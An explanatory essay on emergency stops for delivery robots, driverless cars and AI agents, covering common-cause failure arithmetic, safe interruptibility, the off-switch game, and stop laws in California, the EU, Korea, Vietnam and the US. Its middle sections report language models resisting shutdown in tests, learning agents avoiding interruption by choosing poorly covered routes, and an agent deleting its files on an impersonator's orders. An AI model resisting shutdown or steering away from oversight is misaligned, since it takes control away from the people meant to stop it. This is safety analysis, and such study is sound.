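Parts from different makers may still share a fault. In a handbook on risk assessment, the US nuclear regulator, NRC, notes that a different manufacturer may not mean a different design. Two radio modules with different labels may contain the same faulty chip. The handbook also describes a 1998 failure at the Sequoyah nuclear plant, where feedwater pumps driven by electric motors and others driven by turbines both failed because of their packing, the material that seals a pump's shaft. An auditor who had listed them only as "motor pump" and "turbine pump" would have missed the packing. Such cases seem to be rare,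 since the regulator's data for 2006 to 2020 contain no shared failure across different types of these pumps.

Physically separating the stop circuits probably makes a single cause less likely to disable them all. In a preliminary review of 341 common-cause failures at American reactors between 1989 and 2021, the NRC found that only about 10 per cent involved similar components in different reactor units. The database records failures unit by unit, so it may miss some links between units. A robot less than a metre long has little room to separate two circuits, but running the wires along opposite sides makes one collision less likely to cut both.

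### The arithmetic of shared causes

A machine might have three stops that each fail once in every 100 times it needs to stop. If the failures are independent, all three stops fail together once in a million times (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). But if a tenth of each stop's failures come from a single cause that disables all three, that cause alone defeats every stop once in 1,000 times (0.1 × 0.01).

The beta factor model, which NRC's handbook describes, splits a stop's failure probability *Q* into an independent part, (1 − β)*Q*, and a shared part, β*Q*, where β is the shared fraction. The chance that three stops with the same *Q* all fail is therefore about β*Q* + ((1 − β)*Q*)³. With *Q* = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the first term is 0.001 and the second is less than a millionth.

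| Arrangement | All stops fail about once in |
|---|---|
| Three independent stops | 1,000,000 demands |
| Three stops, a tenth of failures shared | 1,000 demands |
| Four stops, a tenth of failures shared | 1,000 demands |
| Three stops, each ten times as reliable, a tenth of failures shared | 10,000 demands |
| Two stops that share a tenth of their failures, and a third that shares nothing | 93,000 demands |

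Adding a fourth stop with the same weakness barely reduces the chance that all the stops fail together. Making every stop ten times as reliable reduces that chance tenfold, but separating one of the three stops from the other two reduces it about 93-fold. In a fleet of 1,000 robots that each need an emergency stop once a week, all three stops would fail together about once in 19 years if they were independent, but about once a week if they shared a tenth of their failures.

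In the beta factor model, a shared cause always disables every stop in the group. The NRC also describes a more detailed model in which some shared causes leave one of three components working. If half of the shared causes do so, the combined failure rate in the example falls to about 1 in 2,000. The NRC considers the simpler model useful when data are scarce, as they are for delivery robots.

A tenth is a plausible value for β, though nobody has measured it for such a robot. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) describes a scoring method for digital control systems in nuclear power plants. An assessor grades a system from A to E on eight factors, adds up the points and divides by 51,000. A system graded A on every factor gets a β of 0.3, at which the three stops in the example would fail together about once in 330 demands. A system graded E on every factor gets 0.001,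 which reduces that to about once in 90,000. Grading depends on judgment, so an audit should give a range instead of a single figure.

### The limits of testing

If a stop works in all of 1,000 trials, the maker can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent. A stop with that failure rate would get through 1,000 trials without a failure about 5 per cent of the time, because 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The limit at this confidence level is roughly three divided by the number of trials, so the maker would need about three million trials without a failure to show that a stop fails less than once in a million demands. At one trial a minute, day and night, these would take nearly six years.

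The limit also applies only to the conditions that the maker tested. A thousand stops on dry pavement don't establish the failure rate on wet leaves, and trials of one software version may not apply after an update. Athena's radio stop was switched 1,000 times in each of five conditions, but these count as 5,000 trials only if the stop is equally reliable in all five.

Testing each stop separately can also miss a shared cause of failure. Suppose the invented robot's three computer-dependent stops each pass 1,000 trials. Multiplying the upper limits on their failure rates suggests that all three fail together less than once in 37 million demands. But the main computer was working in every trial, so this figure leaves out the chance that the computer fails and disables all three.

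A better test is to disable a shared part on purpose. For example, the maker can freeze the main computer and then try each stop. Any stop that needs the computer will fail on the first attempt, so one trial may reveal more than thousands of ordinary ones. With eight shared parts and five stops, there are only 40 combinations to try. These tests are less likely to catch partial faults, such as a computer that steers wrongly but still answers every message, because a part can malfunction in many more ways than it can stop working entirely.

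The audit may miss some causes because nobody thinks of them. On 19 September 2008, an electrical fault in CERN's Large Hadron Collider released several tonnes of helium into its tunnel. Sakharov recounts that the flow was much larger than in the worst accident treated as credible in an earlier risk analysis. CERN had to revise the analysis and its protective measures. The operator of a robot fleet can learn from less serious events by including in the audit every unexplained failure to stop, even if nobody was hurt.

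### How an AI can learn to avoid stops

In the robot's audit table, the AI is part of the main computer, but it can make the stops less effective even when all the equipment is working. It chooses the route, which affects whether the robot has mobile coverage and whether anyone is close enough to press the stop button. An AI that keeps learning may start choosing routes where people interrupt it less.

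Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, explain how this can happen with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A warehouse robot receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside, which its owners consider more important. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it gets no reward. Ignoring the time it takes to go out, an outdoor trip is worth 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors. If people interrupted fewer than 40 per cent of its outdoor trips, it would still learn to go out.

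A robot that learns to stay indoors because it is interrupted less there does no harm, but the same process could teach it to disable its stop button. A delivery robot could also learn to prefer streets with poor radio coverage because its supervisor interrupts it less there. If those streets are also empty, the AI's preference has weakened both the radio stop, which depends on coverage, and the button, which depends on someone being nearby to press it. Inspecting either stop would reveal no fault.

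Orseau and Armstrong call a learning system safely interruptible if interruptions do not change what it eventually learns to do. However often people have interrupted it, it should come to act as if nobody would ever do so again. In their scheme, an interruption temporarily replaces the robot's usual rule for choosing actions, π, with another rule, π_INT, such as "stand still". The robot's behaviour then follows

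θ*I* · π_INT + (1 − θ*I*) · π,

where *I* is 1 if the situation calls for an interruption and 0 if it does not, and θ is the probability that the robot obeys. The value of θ rises towards 1 as the robot learns. It starts lower because a robot that people always interrupt in the same place may never find out what it could achieve there.

The robot therefore deliberately ignores some stops while it is learning. In one schedule the paper allows, the probability of ignoring a stop is *c*/√*n*, where *n* is the number of times the robot has been in that situation and *c* is at most 1. If *c* is 1, the robot ignores one stop in ten after 100 visits and one in 100 after 10,000. That may be acceptable for correcting a robot during training, but an emergency stop has to work the first time, so it needs separate equipment.

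Whether interruptions distort the learning depends on the method. Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, estimates the value of an action by assuming that the robot will make the best available choice next, so a forced stop does not lower the estimate. Another method, Sarsa, uses the robot's actual next action, even if people forced it, so the robot learns to avoid places where they interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions, and that Sarsa becomes so with a small change, which replaces the forced action in the calculation with one the robot would have chosen itself.

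The conditions are hard for a real machine to meet. The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa assume that the robot can always get from any situation to any other, which isn't true of one that can fall down stairs. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether the result extends to policy search, a family of methods that adjust the robot's behaviour directly. In a fleet, interrupting one robot may also change what all of them learn from a shared server. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the definition to agents that learn together.

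Even where the proofs hold, they apply only once the robot has received the stop signal, and a safely interruptible robot cannot receive one in a tunnel without coverage.

### The off-switch game

An AI that can plan ahead might avoid a stop even if nobody has ever interrupted it. For example, a robot whose only aim is to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off-switch, since it cannot fetch coffee once it is off. To address this problem, *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposes a robot that aims to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is.

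In the game, the robot can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or tell the person its plan and let her veto it. Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and she knows which it is.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act immediately | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
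| Ask a well-informed person | +10 | 0 | 6 |
| Ask, get no answer and go ahead | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Ask, get no answer and stay off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Asking is worth 4 more than acting on average, because the person prevents a loss of 10 in 40 per cent of cases. The robot therefore has a reason to leave its off-switch working. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the person chooses rationally and the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly.

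Real people make mistakes. If the person chooses correctly with probability *q*, whether the action is good or bad, asking is worth 10*q* − 4. Asking is then better than acting without asking only if the person is right more than 60 per cent of the time. This threshold rises with the robot's confidence, so a robot that is 99 per cent sure the action is good should ask only someone who is right more than 99 per cent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board. The car should not give the child an off-switch.

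A wrongly confident robot is therefore hard to correct. Designers cannot solve this by making it doubt everything, because then it would be of little use. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any pattern of robot beliefs and human errors, partly because the original paper's assumptions about both are usually unrealistic.

The argument also holds only if a person can answer. If nobody can veto the action and the robot goes ahead after waiting, asking is worth 2, the same as acting immediately. If the robot stays off when nobody answers, asking is worth nothing. If the supervisor answers with probability *r* and silence means "stay off", asking is worth 6*r*, which is less than 2 when *r* is below one third. In a district with coverage that poor, a robot that chose whichever option was worth more would act without asking.

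The model also assumes that the robot can learn what the person wants only from her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable its off-switch, find out more and then decide for itself. Uncertainty can give a robot a reason to accept a stop, but the robot still needs a working link and a button it cannot disable.

### The dispute over shutdown resistance

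In tests, some language models, including one controlling a robot dog, have interfered with their own shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that this evidence is too limited to support the claim that AI threatens humanity's survival because people could not switch it off.

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a series of mathematics problems and told them partway through that a shutdown was coming. The three most capable models resisted the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the researchers told the models to allow it, the rate fell to zero for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, both from OpenAI, but only to 72 per cent for xAI's Grok 4. An instruction that gave the shutdown priority over everything else reduced Grok 4's rate to 2 per cent.

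Thorstad objects that this was one study of one task with nothing harmful at stake, and that most of the remaining problem came from a single model. Unclear instructions also explain part of the result. In a follow-up by researchers at Google DeepMind, three leading models stopped resisting when they were told how to comply with the shutdown. They also stopped when they were told why it was happening.

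The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved that, under certain conditions, an agent that prefers the results of staying on will try to prevent anyone from pressing its shutdown button. One condition is that the agent cares only about those results, and not about whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad replies that a request to shut down is evidence that something may be wrong, as the person's veto is in the off-switch game, and that an agent that respects people's wishes would care about disobeying them. He compares such an agent to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. Thornley thinks it would be difficult to create agents that always do what people want. Thorstad accepts that they may sometimes disobey, but thinks this is far from showing that they would ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

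His criticism is convincing about human extinction, because one study of a single, harmless task is weak evidence for so large a claim. It is less reassuring for someone who has to stop a robot in the street. Resistance in 2 per cent of runs is twice the failure rate of each stop in the earlier example, and a frightened pedestrian will not word a request carefully or give reasons for it. Nobody knows how often a model driving a real machine would resist, so a designer cannot reliably estimate the failure rate of a stop that depends on the model's cooperation.

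Training an AI to be indifferent to shutdown also makes it give up rewards it could have earned by running longer. Carissa Cullen and colleagues reward agents for having no preference about how long they run. Thorstad gives the example of a simple game in which an agent can press a button to extend play from two moves to five and so collect more coins. An indifferent agent passes up the longer game half the time, however many coins it offers. A relay that cuts the motor power avoids this problem because it works whatever the AI has learned to prefer.

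### Keeping the stop out of the AI's reach

The stop should be where neither the AI nor an intruder can alter it. Similarly, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers of AI agents in general to build shutdown mechanisms that work outside the agent's own reasoning and that the agent cannot tamper with. CERN applies the same principle to ordinary control software. According to Sakharov, its ATLAS experiment has a separate safety system that can put the detector's equipment into a safe state independently of the system that normally runs it.

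On the delivery robot, this means putting the stop's timer and radio receiver on their own circuit board. The main computer can send the board an "all is well" signal but has no connection through which it could change the board's program or time limit. The board can also measure the wheel speed itself and cut the power if the robot exceeds a walking pace, even while the main computer is still sending that signal.

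Remote updates are the most likely way for an intruder to get in. If the maker updates the safety board over the mobile network, anyone who steals the maker's credentials can disable the stops on the whole fleet. The maker can prevent this by requiring a technician to plug in a cable for each update. At 20 minutes per robot, updating 1,000 robots takes about 333 hours of work, so it helps to keep the board's program short enough that it rarely needs changing.

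The rule does not cover several dangers. The AI still chooses where the robot goes, so even a stop button that it cannot disable is useless if it takes the robot down a road with no pedestrians to press it. A humanoid robot needs its balancing software to stop without falling, so the only stop that the software cannot block may be one that makes the robot fall over.

Stopping one machine may also leave its task running elsewhere, a problem Perez describes for AI agents in general. If the delivery software responds to a stopped robot by sending another, people have to stop the software too. Protecting a stop from tampering does not prevent misuse or ensure that somebody presses it when they should.

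## Deciding who may stop the machine and who must be able to

A stop that anyone can use is quick but invites misuse. Requiring a password or a badge protects it better, but the person who sees the danger may then be unable to use it. Perez imagines a kitchen fire in which an AI agent lets an internet-connected oven overheat, and the only person in the room is a child who has no account and does not understand the system. A passer-by can face the same problem with a delivery robot. If only the company's staff can stop it, a pedestrian who sees it heading for a pushchair has to find a telephone number, get through and explain where the robot is. Even if that takes only a minute, a robot moving at 6 km/h travels 100 metres in that time.

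The right to stop a machine and the ability to stop it can belong to different people. A police officer may have the right to halt a driverless car but no control that stops it. A contractor who maintains the car's software might be able to halt the car in seconds but not know whether the contract allows it.

### The escalator at Davis station

Anyone can press an escalator's emergency stop without a password or permission, but no rider did so in the fatal accident at Davis station, near Boston, in February 2026. As Steven McCluskey's shirt tightened around his throat, two riders pulled at him briefly and moved on, while others passed on the adjacent stairs. The first call for help came after about twenty minutes, and a transit employee finally stopped the escalator.

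Indifference does not fully explain this. Perez cites a study of security-camera footage in which at least one bystander stepped in during nine out of ten public conflicts. Conflicts differ from machine accidents, but some people at Davis station also tried to help, pulling at the man while leaving the machine running. A publicity campaign can teach people to stop the machine first. There was a quick rescue after Boston's campaign, but one case is not enough to show that the campaign made the difference.

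Washington's transit authority once chose the opposite policy and left the emergency stop buttons on its escalators unpublicised, because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. The fear had some basis, because an emergency stop halts an escalator abruptly, while other stops slow it gently over up to 60 inches (1.5 metres).

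London's railway byelaws deter pranksters with a fine for anyone who stops an escalator when there is no emergency. A fine works only if somebody can identify the culprit, and Perez notes that this may be impossible when everyone present can reach the button. A delivery robot's cameras may make identification easier. A false stop is also less harmful on a slow wheeled robot than on an escalator, because nobody is riding the robot. A driverless taxi has passengers and a humanoid may fall over, so a stop control that anyone can use needs to bring those machines to rest gently.

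Even trained people with a clear duty to stop often fail to do so. Pilots have the controls, training and authority to abandon a landing and go around, and they must do so if their approach is unstable. Perez reports that they go around in only about 3 per cent of unstable approaches.

A remote supervisor's task is harder in some ways, because people become less alert when they watch a process that rarely needs them, and they tend to trust a machine when it is wrong. Perez borrows the term "liability sponge" for a person who takes the blame for a system they don't really control. The supervisor with the blank screen could become one if her employer holds her responsible for a robot that no longer receives her commands.

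### Four questions about any stop

Perez breaks the design of a stop into four questions and compares how the law answers them for older machines.

| | Escalator | Refinery or chemical plant | Railway |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can people stop? | The whole machine, at once | The plant, in stages, because an abrupt stop is dangerous | One train, with effects on the others |
| Who may stop it? | Anyone present | Qualified staff, or regulators and courts | Passengers can raise the alarm, and drivers and controllers check it and act |
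| What evidence justifies a stop? | A visible danger | Limits that standards and licences set beforehand | Triggers that a rulebook sets for each role |
| Whose knowledge counts? | Anybody's | That of certified experts and regulators | That of passengers and professionals |

A slow delivery robot with a spring-closed brake resembles the escalator. Anyone can see when it is about to hit someone, and stopping it is safe, so there is little reason to restrict who may press its stop button.

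A humanoid holding a heavy load is more like the refinery, because cutting its power can hurt people nearby. American federal law leaves the emergency shutdown of a hazardous plant to "qualified operators". Other workers have only the right to refuse work they reasonably believe would kill or seriously injure them. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California required refinery owners to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge of a unit order one. A warehouse could similarly give everyone a control that makes the humanoid put down its load and sit, and give only trained staff the control that cuts its power.

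A driverless taxi with a passenger is more like the train. The passenger may be the first to notice that something is wrong, but cannot see whether a lorry is close behind. A button in the cabin can therefore make the car pull over and alert the company's staff, who can check on the passenger and send a warning to other cars in the fleet.

### Police and driverless taxis

Perez's questions help identify what went wrong when a Cruise taxi pulled away from a San Francisco police officer in 2022. The officer had the authority to stop a car, and his own observation was sufficient evidence, but he had no way to keep the taxi in place.

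Phil Ting, a member of California's state assembly, responded to such problems with a law, AB 1777. Land Line reports that he said driverless cars in San Francisco had impeded fire engines, driven into crime scenes and dragged a pedestrian. The Office of Assemblymember Phil Ting (2024) announced the governor's signature on 27 September 2024. The law's main duties began on 1 July 2026 and apply to companies whose cars drive on California's roads with no human operator inside.

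Under the text published by FindLaw, each company must monitor its cars continuously and keep a free telephone line open to emergency officials whenever any of its cars is on a public road. A staff member who knows where the cars are and what they are doing must answer within 30 seconds. That person must be able to immobilise a car, move it as the official directs or let the official move it. Every car must also have a two-way voice device that connects nearby officials to such a staff member within 30 seconds.

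A car moving at 40 km/h covers about 330 metres in thirty seconds, and the thirty-second limit applies only to the wait for an answer. During San Francisco's power cut in December 2025, city dispatchers spent an average of nearly six minutes on each call to Waymo. The telephone line is therefore more useful for clearing a stationary car out of a fire engine's way than for stopping one that is about to hit somebody.

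Some cars have an override system that lets a person inside take control. Companies must give police and firefighters access to it and train them to use it, so that they can immobilise the car completely or drive it away. Companies must also prepare a plan for emergency crews that covers how to remove the vehicle from the road, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech. The override may still work when the telephone line does not, but an officer has to get into the car to use it, which is hardly possible while the car is moving at speed.

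The law exempts most lorries and other commercial vehicles rated at 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more from the voice device, the override and the rule that makes permit renewals depend on compliance. The telephone line remains compulsory. This leaves the heaviest vehicles with the fewest controls at the roadside, although a 36-tonne lorry at 90 km/h has 50 times the kinetic energy of a two-tonne car at 54 km/h. The exemption became more important in April 2026, when the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) lifted its ban on driverless vehicles of that weight (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). AB 1777 allows the department to write separate rules for these heavier vehicles.

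Autonomous vehicles have blocked emergency crews outside California too. *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* mentions a bystander's video from Austin, Texas, that shows a Waymo car blocking an ambulance after a shooting that killed three people outside a bar.

### Emergency boundaries and notices

California also lets emergency officials order driverless cars to leave or avoid an area for a specified time. The law calls this order an emergency geofencing message, and the company has two minutes to pass it on to its fleet. The police in Chandler, Arizona, had no such procedure for the delivery robot Dot.

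The two-minute limit applies to the company's order, not to the time the cars take to leave. A car travelling at 40 km/h may drive 1.3 kilometres before it receives an order sent at the last moment. The California DMV explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that it changed its definition of the area to match the statute, which requires the company to "issue direction to its fleet". Under the department's announcement, which is stricter, no driverless car may enter the area, any car inside must leave, and violations may lead to the restriction or suspension of a company's permit.

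Officials also have to prepare before an emergency. Once they tell a company that they want to send such messages, it has 30 business days to give them the information they need. A police force without that information may have to rely on the telephone.

Since July 2026, officers have also been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when they see a driverless car break a traffic rule. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) describes the procedure. An officer can leave the notice with the car's registration papers or hand it to the company's representative. The company must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it for priority review because the car seemed dangerous. A company that misses the deadline can lose its permit.

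A notice does not stop the car. Under the law, as published in FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code*, a notice also creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the company may dispute it. Notices can still help prevent the next incident, because they show the department which faults recur. The department can then limit a company's fleet size, its area, its speed or the weather in which its cars may drive. Cutting a car's top speed from 60 to 40 km/h, for example, would reduce its braking distance at top speed by more than half.

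Most of these powers depend on a working link. If a car has lost contact, staff may be unable to immobilise it even if they answer the telephone within 30 seconds, and the car won't receive the emergency boundary. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* addresses this when a company applies to put its cars into public service. The company must certify that it monitors each car and its link through a redundant communications network. It must also describe what backups and abilities the car has if the link fails or degrades, and how the car will come to a "complete controlled stop", out of traffic if practicable, if its driving system fails in a way that endangers people.

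These passages require the company to explain its lost-link policy but do not prescribe one. The policy can therefore vary with the machine and the road, but the department must rely on the company's description of it. A machine also might not follow its policy, as happened with the Navy's Fire Scout helicopter.

### Stop commands from the wrong people

Anyone who can impersonate an authorised person can misuse a remote stop. Perez recounts how an AI agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative rights on the orders of a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's.

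California's telephone line could have a similar weakness. AB 1777 sets a deadline for answering but no method for checking that the caller is a police officer or dispatcher. Companies may have their own checks, but each one takes time. A car moving at 40 km/h travels about another 220 metres in the 20 seconds a caller might spend finding a code.

The check may also turn away people who need help. Suppose a company receives 1,000 requests a year to stop a car, and ten come from pranksters or robbers. A secret code would block those ten, but if one genuine caller in twenty does not have the code, it would also block about 50 genuine requests. The code is then worthwhile only if a malicious stop does more than about five times as much harm as refusing a genuine request. A malicious stop seems unlikely to do that much harm when it affects a single car that pulls over gently and keeps its doors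 locked.

A false stop order does more harm when it affects many machines. Halting 1,000 taxis at once can block a city's ambulances, as Waymo's stranded cars partly did by accident. A false order to move a car is also more dangerous than a false order to stop it. A company can therefore let almost anyone stop one car but require proof of identity before it halts a fleet, clears a district or moves a car at a caller's request.

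An intruder may also attack the equipment that carries out the stop. In 2017 investigators found malicious software, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. Attackers had designed it to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state, and investigators found it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. If an intruder disables a robot's stop without triggering it, the change may go unnoticed, which is a reason to test stops regularly. California requires driverless-car companies to certify that their vehicles meet current industry standards for defending against intrusions and "false vehicle control commands".

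A government may distrust the machine's maker. In July 2026 the Trump administration announced restrictions on new Chinese-made humanoid and four-legged robots, according to *Terrifying Rescue Robot Comes With Instructions To ‘Kill It’*. Officials warned that foreign adversaries could use connected robots to collect data or watch people, or could interfere with the robots remotely. The article cites no case of a maker doing so.

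The warning reveals a conflict between safety and security. A maker that can connect to every robot it has sold can stop them all when it discovers a dangerous fault, but it can also stop them all during a political dispute. If an owner cuts the maker's connection, the maker can no longer stop that owner's robots for either reason. The owner can keep most of the safety benefit by running a stop channel that the maker cannot use, provided that each robot's safety circuit responds to it without relying on the maker's software.

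### How few AI laws require a stop

Perez surveyed forty instruments that govern AI, including laws, international agreements, technical standards and companies' own policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop a system or to make stopping possible. They are the European Union's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, Vietnam's AI law, two Chinese measures on AI services and two Korean framework acts. Of these, only the European act, the Vietnamese law and the older Korean act provide for stopping a system in operation. The other four mostly deal with suspending a service, removing content or ending a licence.

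The survey understates how much law applies to mobile machines because Perez left out rules, such as vehicle codes, for activities that existed before AI. The seven therefore exclude California's new duties for driverless cars and a Texas law requiring the state to suspend or restrict an automated vehicle that is not in safe operating condition. Perez also says that the list is probably not exhaustive. The finding is good evidence that general AI laws seldom deal with stopping, but weak evidence of how well countries regulate driverless vehicles.

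Under Article 14(4)(e) of the European Union's AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a safe state. The provider must build this in, and the organisation that uses the system must assign the overseers. That organisation must also suspend use of the system if it has reason to think the system presents a risk.

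No public authority may press the stop button itself. Authorities can order a company to withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules, and they must set a deadline of no more than fifteen working days. Such an order may keep a dangerous robot model off the market for years, but a robot that is already out of control must be stopped within seconds. The requirement is also not yet in effect, because the Union has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

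Korea's older framework act gives the head of any central government agency a more direct power, to require developers, providers and users of AI services to activate an emergency shutdown "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies". They must comply unless they have a good reason not to. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build such a shutdown, so an agency could order a company to activate one that it was never required to install.

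Perez thinks Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, divides the responsibilities most clearly. Developers and providers must respond to a serious incident by correcting, suspending or recalling the system and telling the authorities. The authorities can also require a suspension or recall. Systems that were already running have at least twelve months to comply, though the authorities may ask for a system to stop sooner if it could cause serious harm.

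The Chinese measures in the survey concern online services and their content. China's industry ministry has since proposed ethical rules for humanoid robots, according to Head Topics' *China Proposes Emotional Kill Switch for Humanoid Robots*, a summary of a report in *The Guardian*. The proposed rules include a one-click shutdown of the robot's "emotional mode", meant to keep users from becoming dependent on its simulated feelings. A robot with this mode off can still move and collide with people. The summary mentions no control for stopping the robot's movements, though the ministry's full text may contain one.

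### The American bill

Perez finds that no American law written specifically for AI lets an official halt a running system. The government has used other laws instead. On 12 June 2026 it issued an export-control order that barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's AI models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone, and full access did not return until 1 July. Similarly, if a regulator orders a fleet company to halt cars with one faulty part, the company might have to halt its whole fleet if it cannot tell which cars have that part.

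Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House in July 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would require developers above certain thresholds of computing power and revenue to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off access to it and shut it down. It would also give the Secretary of Homeland Security a specific power to order developers to do so after certain kinds of incident defined in the bill.

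Such an order could stop a robot if the developer's model steers it from a server. If the robot carries its own copy of the model, the developer has to get a command to the robot. A small company that trains its own driving model might also fall below the thresholds.

California's legislature had passed a broader bill, S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut down a model and all the versions of it that they controlled, and to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. That precaution matters for vehicles because shutting down an AI that is driving 1,000 cars on the motorway would leave them all without a driver at once.

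### Which rules cover a machine that nobody can reach

| Rule | Status | Who can stop the machine or order a stop | If nobody can reach the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 1777 | In force since July 2026 | Company staff at officials' request, or police and firefighters at the car | Remote orders fail, but an override may work once somebody gets in |
| California DMV's deployment rules | Adopted in April 2026, with some parts starting later | The department, by restricting permits | The company must describe what the car does, but the rules set no single response |
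| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 | The user organisation's overseers | The article does not deal with a command that fails to arrive |
| EU machinery regulation | Due to apply from early 2027 | The machine's supervisor | Covered: the machine must not operate while its supervisory function is inactive |
| Korea's older framework act | In force | Any central government agency | Not covered, and the company may have built no shutdown |
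| Vietnam's AI law | In force since March 2026 | Developers, providers and the authorities | Not covered by the duties that Perez describes |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in Congress | The Secretary of Homeland Security | Not covered if the AI runs aboard and has lost its link |
| China's humanoid proposals | Draft | The user or operator, for the emotional mode | Not covered by the shutdown that Head Topics describes |

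The European machinery regulation comes closest to solving the problem because it makes loss of supervision a reason to stop. Most other rules give someone the right to order a stop, which helps only if the order reaches the machine. Even the European regulation depends on working equipment on the machine, such as a watchdog timer.

Requiring a stop by law does not ensure that it will work. Perez compares this with railways, where no rule can shorten the distance a train needs to brake at a given speed, but a speed limit can keep that distance short enough for the line. Similarly, a regulator might limit a delivery robot to walking pace in districts with poor mobile coverage, or require a smaller battery for a robot whose stops all depend on one computer. California's DMV can already restrict where and how fast a company's autonomous cars drive.

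Such conditions have to be in place before the machine sets out, because most official powers take too long to use during an emergency. An American workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger, for example, cannot close the plant, and the Secretary of Labor has to ask a court for an order. The federal environmental regulator can issue an order without going to court when a lawsuit is impractical, and that order lasts up to sixty days. Either procedure might keep a dangerous fleet parked the following week, but a robot with a two-hour battery will probably run out of power before a judge considers the request.

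Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain a working stop at every point where people can halt an AI system, so that they can still halt it if one stop fails. The proposal would also give public authorities emergency powers over the infrastructure that such systems run on, and require companies to plan for stops that fail. For a delivery robot, the duty to maintain stops would apply separately to the button, the radio receiver and the timer. An inspector could then fault a company for a broken button even if the radio stop worked and nobody had yet needed the button.

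When all the stops fail, somebody on the street has to decide whether to use force. The maker of the ThreeHalves robot publishes which parts to damage, but as Newsweek's article on the robot points out, this does not make it lawful to shoot at them. Whether someone may shoot may depend on firearms laws, workplace rules, company policies, insurance and the danger to people nearby. A fleet company could remove some of the doubt by agreeing, in its plan for emergency crews, that police may wreck a machine that does not respond. Officers would then not have to wonder during a chase who will pay for the machine, but the owner's consent would not entitle them to fire towards bystanders.
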